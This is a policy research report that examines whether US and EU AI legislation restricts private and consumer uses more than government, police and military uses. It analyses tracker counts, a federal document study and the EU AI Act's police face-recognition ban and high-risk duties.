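# Why AI legislation concentrates on consumer harms rather than state uses

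## What counts as a consumer harm, a state use and an AI law?

Legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the statutes that govern how companies, individuals and public bodies build and use AI systems. In the United States, state legislatures pass most of it. In the European Union (EU), its core is one regulation, the AI Act of 2024. Critics often complain that these laws concentrate on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), chatbots and other company products, and do not address governments' own use of AI. They say that military and intelligence uses in particular are either exempt or subject only to rules that the executive writes for itself.

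Whether AI legislation concentrates on consumer harms rather than state uses depends on what one counts. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) object that the media apply the label "AI legislation" to laws with very little in common. For example, reporters described acts from Colorado and California as landmark AI laws, though Colorado's targets discrimination by automated decision systems and California's deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Curl and Rozenshtein would sort laws by the harm they address and by the actor they target, from chip makers to end users. Testing the claim about state uses also requires sorting laws by who operates the AI and for what purpose.

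### Private, civilian and national security uses

A consumer harm is a harm to people as users, customers or targets of AI products and content that private parties make or use. For example, someone who generates a fake nude image of a classmate and posts it online causes a consumer harm. The word "consumer" is loose here, since the classmate has bought nothing, and some researchers use it more narrowly. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* reserves "consumer protection" for bills that apply existing law on unfair, deceptive or abusive business practices to AI. Most deepfake laws would not count under that definition, so two studies of the same legislatures can appear to disagree because they define the term differently.

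State use is the use of AI by any public body. In this report, "state" means public authority in general, and "US state" means one of the fifty American states. State use has two parts, which lawmakers treat very differently.

Civilian government use includes benefits, schools, courts, policing, immigration and general administration. For years, judges across the United States have consulted COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk assessments for criminal sentencing. A private firm developed COMPAS, but a judge's reliance on it counts as a state use because the judge is exercising public power.

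National security use means use by armed forces and intelligence services, or by other bodies for defence or security purposes. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Some of these companies also sell ordinary commercial AI, but on a classified network the user is the military, and the public sees almost nothing of how it uses the systems.

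Separating civilian from national security state uses matters for the test because a legislature might restrict AI in welfare offices and police stations but not in the army. Comparing private uses with all government uses would hide that difference.

Some products belong to every group. Clearview AI sells face recognition software that compares a photograph with billions of images scraped from social networks. Fortune (2020) reported that the company's clients in early 2020 included US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Department of Justice, and had also included Walmart and the National Basketball Association. Curl and Rozenshtein note that US police had run nearly a million searches with the software by 2023. In March 2026 the headquarters of the US Army's special forces groups ordered five licences for $78,750, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army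 special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem* (2026).

The software does much the same thing in each setting, but the law that applies depends on the customer. People whose faces Clearview collected have sued the company under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which binds private firms. Massachusetts restricts face recognition by its police, and some cities forbid their agencies to use it, but neither these rules nor the Illinois act governs a special forces command.

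Clearview's known retail clients date from its early years, but Corsight AI, an Israeli firm, has a similar mix of retail and state users today. It offers face recognition to shops in the Philippines for catching shoplifters, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight AI strikes new partnership for retail facial recognition in the Philippines*. It is also a subcontractor for British police camera vans, according to the National Herald's *UK facial recognition rollout linked to Israeli tech used in Gaza*. Israeli soldiers have used its software in Gaza, according to New York Times reporting cited in Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers*. The army first used the technology there to find hostages among people fleeing, and later to identify members of Hamas. The purpose can therefore change while the user and the product stay the same,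 and a law that sorts by purpose has to account for this.

The boundary of national security is also vague. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs how US security agencies adopt AI, defines the "national security enterprise" as the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies that use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role". An immigration agency could fall inside or outside that definition depending on the task. In doubtful cases, the purpose of the use is a better guide than the name of the agency.

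### Restriction, permission and who can undo them

A law can mention AI without limiting it. A restrictive provision forbids a use of AI or attaches duties to it. An enabling provision funds, authorises or speeds up a use, or provides for its study.

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is restrictive. It criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also requires online platforms to let people report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a report, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is mainly enabling because it set up a federal programme to coordinate and promote AI research.

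One statute often contains both restrictive and enabling provisions. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* identifies two AI provisions in the US defence policy law for 2024. One is mildly restrictive because it requires the Department of Defense to set up a process for assessing whether it uses AI ethically and responsibly. The other orders a study of weaknesses in military applications of AI, which restricts nobody. It therefore makes more sense to compare individual provisions than whole laws, since a single label for this law would misdescribe one of the two.

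Bills in the US states show the same mixture. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) sorts them into regulatory, promotional and procedural bills. Procedural bills set up task forces, studies and reports, and create no substantive policy. Promotional and procedural bills both fall on the enabling side of the line. A task force may lead to a restriction later, but it doesn't itself require anyone to behave differently.

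The other distinction is between a statute and an executive rule. Only a legislature can pass or repeal a statute, although a court can strike one down. An executive rule is a directive, memorandum or order that the executive issues for itself and can change without the legislature. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a statute. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is an executive rule. It "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden issued on the same subject in October 2024, along with the accompanying guidance. According to the Atlantic Council, the framework issued with Biden's memorandum contained a short list of prohibited uses and a longer list of "high-impact" uses that needed extra oversight. Congress did not vote on the framework's introduction or its withdrawal.

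Executive rules can still restrict. NSPM-11 itself bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or to carry out unlawful surveillance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The weakness lies in durability and enforcement. The department wrote that directive in 2012 and reissued it in 2023, and NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days. NSPM-11 also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. (Plenty of statutes give individuals no right to sue either, but a statute at least binds the executive until the legislature changes it.)

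### Who can make AI law

US states can regulate companies and individuals within their borders, and their own agencies, schools and police. They have no general power over the federal government's armed forces or intelligence services. However, the Atlantic Council expects that future state laws could cover domestic policing, counterterrorism and the National Guard.

Congress can legislate on all three groups of use, mainly by two routes. The first is an ordinary bill, which must pass both chambers and go to the president, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. Most such bills fail. The second is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. It authorises military programmes and imposes conditions on them, but separate appropriations fund them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill, fiscal year 2025 was the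 64th consecutive year for which Congress enacted an NDAA, and many policymakers treat it as a vehicle for other policy. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, for example, became law as part of an NDAA. Congress therefore has a chance every year to restrict military AI.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt regulations that apply directly in every EU country. They passed the AI Act as a regulation and amended it in July 2026 with another, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

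Governments can also make treaties, usually through an international body such as the United Nations. A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Many campaigners prefer this route for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapon systems describes a growing number of governments and nongovernmental organisations that want international regulation or a ban.

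Preemption, the displacement of US state law by federal law, helps determine how far these laws reach. It rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, which courts infer. In March 2026, after two earlier attempts in Congress had failed, the White House proposed a federal AI standard that would preempt state AI rules (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). Preemption could shrink the imbalance between rules on private and government uses by removing restrictions on companies, without protecting anyone from government uses.

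A national security exemption is a clause that places defence, military or intelligence uses outside an AI law. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body uses them. When police and soldiers use the same software, whether the exemption applies can depend on the word "exclusively". A law can also leave out military uses without exempting them, as a statute about chatbots for children does. The complaint about AI law covers both situations, but only an exemption shows that lawmakers considered military or security uses and chose to leave them out.

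### A claim that could turn out false

The term "AI law" has no settled definition. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers texts that directly and substantively address AI. It typically leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains. By that standard, the constitutional limits on police searches and the laws of war are not AI laws, although both bind officials who use AI. An area with no AI laws may therefore still be subject to many other laws.

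The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" ones, such as a healthcare bill that regulates AI diagnostic tools. Its compilers acknowledge that meaningful relevance to AI is difficult to define. Other trackers have a narrower purpose. The International Association of Privacy Professionals lists only bills that apply generally and only to private organisations, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). That list is reasonable for a company's lawyers, but it can't be used to compare private with government uses because it leaves out restrictions on government.

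A count of laws shows where legislators have put their effort, but it doesn't measure how well those laws protect people. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, yet a tally of enacted laws would still include them. One broad statute with a well-funded enforcer may also protect people better than a dozen narrow ones that nobody enforces.

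With those limits, the complaint becomes a testable claim that restrictive provisions in AI statutes fall mainly on private conduct, less on civilian government use, and least on military and intelligence use. The claim would be false for a legislature that had enacted as many restrictions on public bodies as on private ones, or as many on national security use as on civilian agencies. It could be true of the US states but not of Congress, or of enacted laws but not of proposed ones, so each needs its own test. A provision that binds both companies and agencies counts as a restriction on each. Executive rules are not counted, because the complaint is partly about reliance on them.

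Even if AI laws do address consumer harms more often than state uses, neglect of state uses is only one possible explanation. Private uses of AI far outnumber military ones, so a legislature that worried equally about every use would still write more rules for companies.

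## How are AI laws split between consumer harms and government uses?

In 2025, lawmakers in the fifty US states introduced 1,208 bills related to AI, and 144 of them became law, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, sorted the 144 laws mainly by who has to comply. Of these, 67 restrict deepfakes, 28 put mandates on private companies that develop or deploy AI, and 22 put mandates only on the public sector. The remaining 27 contain no mandate. They include a Mississippi law on an AI study task force and a Connecticut law that allows testing of self-driving vehicles.

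The four figures add up to 144, so each law appears in only one group. Of these laws, 27 contain no mandate and the other 117 impose restrictions. Deepfake laws and company mandates make up 95 of the 117 (81%), and public-sector laws make up the other 22 (19%). By this count, US states restricted private conduct about four times as often as they restricted only their own agencies.

Deepfake laws account for most of the wide gap between laws on private conduct and laws on government use. They punish people who make or share deepfakes, or let victims sue them. Apart from these laws, state legislatures regulated AI companies only slightly more often than public bodies, with 28 laws (56%) compared to 22 (44%).

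The number is large partly because a state often needs several deepfake laws. Hayden counted 82 across 38 states between 2023 and 2025, including 26 on sexual images of children, 29 on sexual images of adults and 30 on political content (a few laws fall under more than one heading). A state that wants to cover all three may amend its criminal code twice and its election code once. These laws show that legislators care about deepfakes, but the count of 67 overstates how many different ideas they have about regulating AI.

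MultiState's sorting also undercounts the laws that restrict government, because its public-sector group includes only laws whose mandates fall solely on public bodies. A law that binds both companies and agencies goes into the company group. An earlier version of the count, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), briefly describes each of the 26 company-mandate laws that states had enacted by November. At least three of them also bind public bodies: Texas's broad AI act, a Nevada law on AI in school mental health work, and a Colorado law on face recognition in schools. Counting these three in both groups raises the number of laws that restrict government from 22 to 25, or 21% of the 117.

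The Texas act is some evidence against the view that legislators prefer to regulate companies. As first introduced, it imposed many mandates on the private sector, but legislators then limited many of them to public bodies.

MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, to include state budgets that fund AI, "right to compute" laws that protect access to computing, and laws on self-driving vehicles and face recognition. A narrower definition would mostly reduce the number of laws without mandates. It would have less effect on the comparison between restrictions on the private and public sectors, although excluding face recognition would remove some limits on police and schools.

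### Why a Florida study puts government first

*Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, by a University of Florida student team, sorts more than 1,000 state bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures' public list by theme. Public-sector governance was the largest theme, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113, transparency and labelling with 91, child safety with 72, and biometrics and deepfakes with 64. These counts seem to contradict the view that AI legislation concentrates on consumer harms.

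Public-sector governance also led among the bills that passed. California, Texas, New Mexico, Montana and Louisiana alone passed 25 such bills, while the study lists only ten consumer protection bills that passed nationwide. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), two members of the team, conclude in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* that US states first govern their own use of AI and then regulate harms that are easy to see and enforce against.

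Much of the disagreement with MultiState comes from how the Florida team drew its categories, with one large theme for government and four for private harms. Those four contain 340 bills, against 223 for public-sector governance, and 59 of the listed successes, against at least 25. (The 25 is a minimum because the study names only the five leading states.) A few of the 340 bills also concern government, including nine under transparency and biometrics, but moving them would barely change the result. The same data can therefore support either ranking, depending on whether one compares individual themes or the totals for each side.

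The public-sector theme is also wider than its name suggests. The study defines it as frameworks for "procurement, use, and oversight by government entities", which may include ethics boards. Only 110 of the theme's 223 bills have government use as their application. Another 46 concern education, 31 apply across sectors, 19 concern health and eight concern critical infrastructure. The theme can therefore include bills that govern a state use, such as AI in state schools, alongside bills that set up an ethics board and may not restrict any use.

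NCSL's own categories give a smaller figure for government use. A supplement to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reproduces these categories for 1,033 bills from 2025. NCSL put 12.5% of the bills under government use, or about 129, which is close to Florida's narrower figure of 110. It put 10.5% under private-sector use, but bills on elections, child sexual abuse material and health (the largest category, at 13.3%) are counted separately, so the lower share does not mean that private conduct received less attention.

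Counts of deepfake bills depend heavily on how a study draws its categories. The Florida team found 64 introduced bills on biometrics and deepfakes combined, while MultiState found 67 deepfake bills that became law in the same year. Legislators cannot pass more bills than they introduce, so the Florida team must have put many deepfake bills in other categories or missed them in its dataset, which it describes as preliminary. Bills on sexual images of minors probably went under child safety. The transparency theme explicitly covers the labelling of synthetic media, and 11 of its bills concern elections.

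Definitions explain only part of the difference between the two studies, which also measured different stages of lawmaking. The Florida study lists 18 of the 64 biometrics and deepfake bills as passed, or 28%. For public-sector governance, the five leading states alone passed 25 of the 223 bills, so the rate was at least 11%. It was probably no higher than about 18%, because Jamison and Palacios Figueroa put the total number of new AI laws in 2025 at roughly 100, and subtracting the 59 in other themes leaves about 40. Legislators seem to propose many rules for government but pass a smaller share of them than of biometrics and deepfake bills. In New York, for example, legislators introduced 30 public-sector bills and few became law.

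Government also comes first in Hayden's count, which covers only enacted laws. Of 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, Hayden places 85 under government use, committees and task forces. Deepfakes follow with 82 and consumer protection with 69. Only 33 of the 276 contain rules specific to AI developers or deployers. At first sight, this suggests that US states regulate themselves more than twice as often as they regulate the industry.

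As its name indicates, the largest category includes more than restrictions on government, so its total of 85 laws is too high a count of those restrictions. Hayden reports that 22 states created task forces or committees, many of which only study AI or recommend policies. Hayden lists 16 laws as rules on particular government uses, covering police and face recognition, courts, government employment, and foreign-owned AI services on state devices. The total number of restrictions on government is higher than 16, because some other laws in the category also put duties on agencies.

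Two of the 16 laws are labeled "national security". They keep certain foreign-owned AI services out of state government, and neither governs how an army or intelligence agency uses AI. US states have no general power over those bodies, so a lack of state laws on military AI isn't evidence of legislators' priorities. Counts of state laws are useful only for comparing the regulation of private conduct with that of civilian government use.

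### Counts made for companies

Some widely used trackers leave out much of the law on government. Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies privacy law and policy, tracked 210 state bills that could affect private AI developers and deployers. They included bills about government agencies only if the bills were likely to impose requirements on private vendors. They also excluded changes to criminal statutes and bills about elections, which removed most deepfake laws. Their selection therefore omits much of the largest group of laws on private uses, as well as part of the law on government uses.

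Even with that selection, about 30% of the 210 bills fell under government use and strategy, a category that includes task forces and investment programmes as well as rules for agencies. The share was 43% among bills with a Republican main sponsor and 27% among those with a Democratic one.

The 20 bills that Gluck and colleagues list as enacted are not evidence that US states ignore their own use of AI, because the list excludes measures that deal solely with government use. For instance, it omits Kentucky's SB 4, on high-risk AI in government, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of *The State of State AI* (2025) gives that law as an example of an enacted framework.

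In the supplement, Gluck and colleagues report that Republicans sponsored 40.5% of enacted bills when government bills are included. That percentage requires a total of at least 37 bills, so the list of 20 omits at least 17 enacted bills. The omitted bills could explain why the main report's introduction says that most enacted bills concerned government use or state investment, which is not true of the 20 listed.

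Gluck and colleagues also observe that some Republican-led states, such as Texas and Montana, have adopted bans similar to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, but in laws on government use. Critics had attacked broad laws for private companies as "EU-style" regulation, so these legislatures were apparently willing to restrict public bodies in ways they would not restrict business.

Law firms' trackers of AI legislation also focus on laws that affect companies, since companies are their clients. Epstein Becker Green tracks enacted state AI laws in three areas, none of which is government use: consumer transparency, health care and life sciences, and employment. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* includes laws on police and surveillance, but lists them under "Workplace-Facing" with laws on hiring. Someone who read only the headings of these trackers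 would conclude that US states had passed almost nothing about their own use of AI. The complaint that AI laws focus on consumer harms rather than state uses may come partly from reading these trackers as if they covered all AI law.

### The turn to chatbots in 2026

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, the center's director, Brennen (2026), counted 109 new AI laws in 29 US states by 1 July, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

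The laws changed mainly in subject. Brennen describes a general shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and enacted 14, about 13% of the AI laws enacted by July. Eight of the 14 came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. In 2025, only California and New York had passed such laws. States also passed at least six laws that restrict health insurers' use of AI.

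Brennen's eight observations about the year do not include government use, though this doesn't mean states stopped legislating on it. The centre's review of the previous year, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), found 159 new AI laws and gave rules for state governments' own use of AI as one example of their range. For the same year, MultiState counted 144 laws, and Jamison and Palacios Figueroa counted roughly 100. Because these totals differ so much, a difference of a few percentage points between two trackers means very little.

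Later figures confirm the interest in chatbots but don't supply the missing information on government uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills, close to Brennen's figure. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, reports more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states. On 1 December, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology firms, announced its review of the year. The topics it listed were safety guardrails, chatbots, children's online safety, watermarking and digital replicas.

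None of these figures separates mandates on public bodies from mandates on companies. They show that state legislators focused more on consumer products in 2026, but restrictions on government could also have risen or fallen. MultiState's 2025 breakdown is still the better test of how laws are split between the two.

### Federal documents and the reversed order

In federal documents the state comes first by a wide margin. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, from a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined 684 documents from the AGORA archive. All of them had their last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The study recorded which of 14 sectors each document mentioned and whether it covered the sector in detail. Five of the sectors bear most directly on the comparison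 between consumers and the state:

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail | Detailed share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 269 | 69% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 139 | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 | 39% |

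A document can mention several sectors, and at least 123 must mention both national security and public administration. Even so, nearly eight times as many documents cover national security in detail as cover finance. If these documents were all restrictions, the complaint that AI law concentrates on consumer harms rather than state uses would be plainly false at the federal level.

The 684 documents aren't all restrictions, and many aren't laws. They include enacted statutes, bills that never passed, regulations, executive orders and other agency papers. Each document counts once, so a failed bill weighs as much as a major statute. The executive documents are likely to raise the figures for government, because an administration writes many of its rules for its own agencies. A test of what legislatures have done would have to exclude the executive documents and the failed bills.

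AGORA also enters some parts of laws as separate documents, such as section 14 of a law on flood forecasting and section 4 of a law on human trafficking. If it does the same with the AI sections of the annual defence policy law, that one law could add many documents to the national security total. However, the archive cannot include classified documents, which lowers the total.

The coding method adds some error. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each document and scored every sector from 1 to 3. A score of 1 meant the document didn't mention the sector, and 2 meant it gave the sector no more than a few sentences. A score of 3 meant it explicitly described "governance measures, controls, or obligations", usually over several sentences. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researchers chose this model after comparing five models with six human reviewers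 on six documents. That is a small sample for testing a method they then used to classify hundreds.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the models tended to overstate coverage in documents with governance-related language, and that the scores show only broad patterns. This could affect public administration more than any other sector, because most laws give some agency a task. A bill that ordered the FTC to police chatbots might count as covering public administration, even though no agency would be using one. In that case, the sector's high score would partly reflect government's role as a regulator of AI.

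The most serious problem is how the study defines detailed coverage. A "governance measure" can be a ban on a use of AI, but also an order to create an office, train staff or start a research programme. Several precise paragraphs on how the military should adopt AI faster could therefore receive a score of 3. The study describes its figures only as a measure of attention in documents.

### Concentrated power and vulnerable sectors

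The MIT study also recorded which of 24 risks each document addressed. The risk closest to the worry about unchecked state use of AI is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which covers AI concentrating power and resources among those who control powerful systems. It appears in 21 of the 684 documents, about 3%, and only one of them addresses it in detail.

That result is striking for documents that refer to government so often, but it has two limits. The category covers powerful companies as well as governments, so some of the 21 documents may not concern the state. The coding rules also required a document to address the risk itself, so a law that limited a security agency's use of AI without naming concentrated power as the danger would not count. The figure shows that federal documents on AI rarely discuss concentrated power, but not how often they restrain it in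 practice.

Surveillance receives more attention, though the study doesn't count it separately. The study's category for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale appears in 130 documents, 50 of which cover it in detail. The category covers malicious surveillance, automated censorship and disinformation campaigns, regardless of who carries them out, so a bill against foreign propaganda would count the same way as a limit on domestic spying.

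To judge whether federal attention matches the level of risk, the study compared its document counts with ratings from 272 experts, who scored each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three survey rounds in late 2025. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. They then calculated the gap for each sector and risk by subtracting the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, finance received the top rating of 5 for fraud and scams, which converts to 1. Since 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, the gap is 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8.

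Finance had the largest overall gap by this measure. Its median rating was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents in any broad area of risk mentioned it. Public administration had one of the smallest gaps, since documents mentioned it often and experts rated it above 4 for only three risks. The researchers caution that a rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, so the gaps can be used to rank sectors but not to measure how much regulation is missing. Finance and health care are also subject to many general laws that AGORA leaves out.

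Experts rated national security highly vulnerable to most risks, and documents mention it often, but its gap widened when the researchers accounted for how thoroughly documents covered the sector in connection with each risk. This may be because many of these documents describe programmes at length but their dangers only briefly. That would fit the suspicion that much of the detailed coverage is enabling, although the study did not test it.

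The expert ratings have a more basic limitation as evidence about state power, because they measure how exposed a sector is to harm from AI, not how exposed the public is to harm from that sector. An intelligence agency, for example, is vulnerable in this sense if an attacker could corrupt its systems. The study is therefore good evidence that federal AI documents neglect some consumer industries, but it cannot show that they protect people from the government's own use of AI.

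### Coding restriction separately from promotion

A proper test would record whose use of AI each enacted provision concerns and whether the provision restricts or enables that use. None of the counts above does both for federal law. MultiState separates mandates from laws without them, but only for US states. Langehennig and Roney's categories for state bills do not record who operates the AI. AGORA comes closest, because CSET gives its documents separate labels for governance strategies and for incentives to comply, but the MIT study did not combine those labels with its sector scores.

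The table illustrates such a coding with a sample of seven enacted federal texts. Two are the AI provisions that the Atlantic Council identified in the defence policy law for 2024. Three are texts that the MIT study names as examples of slow passage through Congress. The other two are the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The last column classes each text as restrictive or enabling.

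| Enacted text | Whose use of AI | What it does | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence policy law for 2024, ethics provision | Military | Requires a process for assessing whether use is ethical and responsible | Restrictive |
| Defence policy law for 2024, study provision | Military | Orders a study of weaknesses in military AI | Enabling |
| Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act | Civilian government | Trains officials who buy goods and services | Enabling |
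| Countering Human Trafficking Act, section 4 | Civilian government | Changes agency systems and processes | Enabling |
| Flood Level Observation, Operations, and Decision Support Act, section 14 | Civilian government | Makes AI a possible research topic in a weather service fellowship | Enabling |
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act | Public and private research | Coordinates and promotes AI research | Enabling |
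| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Private parties | Criminalises publishing intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them | Restrictive |

Five of the seven texts deal with the government's own use of AI, and one of those five restricts it. The only text aimed at private conduct is also restrictive. This sample therefore has far more texts about government use than about private conduct, but only one restrictive text on each.

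Seven texts cannot show how common either kind is in federal law. They are included because other researchers happened to name them, and three of them because they took more than a year to pass. They do show that there can be many government documents but very few limits on government.

Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. The trafficking provision might contain safeguards that make it partly restrictive. The ethics provision forbids nothing, so it is only mildly restrictive. A stricter coder could call it enabling, and the sample would then contain no restriction on state use.

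## Which civilian government uses have legislatures restricted?

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence against the claim that AI laws place few restrictions on the state. It binds public authorities as well as companies, except in defence and national security, and one of its strictest rules applies only to law enforcement.

### Live face recognition by European police

That rule bans police from using live face recognition in places open to the public, with some exceptions. *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police cameras in a shopping mall that scan visitors' faces for wanted people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, works in real time, covers a place open to the public, and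 is used for law enforcement.

Unlocking a phone with one's face therefore falls outside the ban, because the phone only checks whether the person is its owner. The ban also doesn't cover a shop that uses face recognition on its own behalf to catch thieves, because it binds the police. The shop must still follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and data protection law also restricts it. If AI laws concentrated on private conduct, one would expect the ban to bind the shop rather than the police.

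Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text, which allows three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. They may also look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a national maximum sentence of at least four years.

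Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and the state may set stricter limits. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

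The police at Prague's airport were among the first affected by the EU ban. According to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, they had used live face recognition on passengers there since 2018. They switched it off in August 2025. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reported that the police attributed the suspension to changes in Czech law, in line with the AI Act, that required a judge to authorise the system. The cameras ran for about six months after the EU ban took effect in February 2025.

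At the end of 2025 the High Court in Prague allowed the system to return. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls the decision the first practical application of the Act's Article 5, which contains the ban. According to Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026), the police were preparing to switch the cameras back on by February 2026, and they and the judges described the new system as isolated, temporary and tightly controlled. The Act interrupted an established police practice and left a court to decide whether it could resume, but it did not end the practice.

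Some lawyers doubted the ban from the start. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asked whether it was "much ado about nothing". National criminal laws differ, so police in some countries may be able to use the exception for suspects more often than police in others. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. Police will need approval within 48 hours to search footage for a particular suspect, but they won't need it to first identify a potential suspect from objective evidence of the crime.

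Regulators also have little record of acting against the police. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier data protection enforcement in this field involved only private firms, such as Clearview AI. A strict rule for police is less effective if the authorities enforcing it are used to pursuing companies.

### The high-risk list

Besides its bans, the Act lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry duties. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* has 25 entries in eight areas. Eleven specifically concern public authorities: five on law enforcement, four on migration and borders, one on courts and one on public benefits. Most of the others, such as those on education and hiring, can apply equally to public and private schools and employers. Only a few, including those on credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, mainly concern private business.

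The entries cover decisions that can change someone's life. AI is high-risk when a benefits office uses it to decide who is eligible for essential assistance, or to reduce or reclaim that assistance. It is also high-risk when a migration authority uses it to help examine asylum claims, or when a court uses it to research facts and law. The European Commission gives the example of police software that estimates how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in.

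The list bans anyone from using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Police may use a risk score that also takes other evidence into account, but the high-risk duties then apply.

Some of these duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system. It must test the system, manage its risks and document how it works. A public authority that uses it has duties of its own:

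- It must assign trained people to oversee the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.
- Before first use, it must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights and send the results to the regulator. (AI in critical infrastructure is an exception.)
- It must register its use in an EU database, and it may not use a system that the provider has failed to register.

The Act is also stricter with the state than with business in that most private companies don't have to carry out the rights assessment or register their use of AI. The main exceptions for the assessment are firms that provide public services and those that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance.

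The EU AI Act allows police, migration and border authorities more secrecy than other agencies. They register their systems in a non-public section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. A journalist could look up a welfare office's system but not a border agency's. The Act also normally requires two trained people to confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

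Penalties are also weaker for public bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches, according to Osborne Clarke. Providers of general-purpose AI models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. Fines may matter less to a public body, since taxpayers would pay them.

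Most of these duties aren't in force yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on live police face recognition and on predicting crime solely from a profile | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including policing, migration, courts and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
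| The same duties for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use by then | 2 August 2030 |
| The same duties for AI in certain large EU databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

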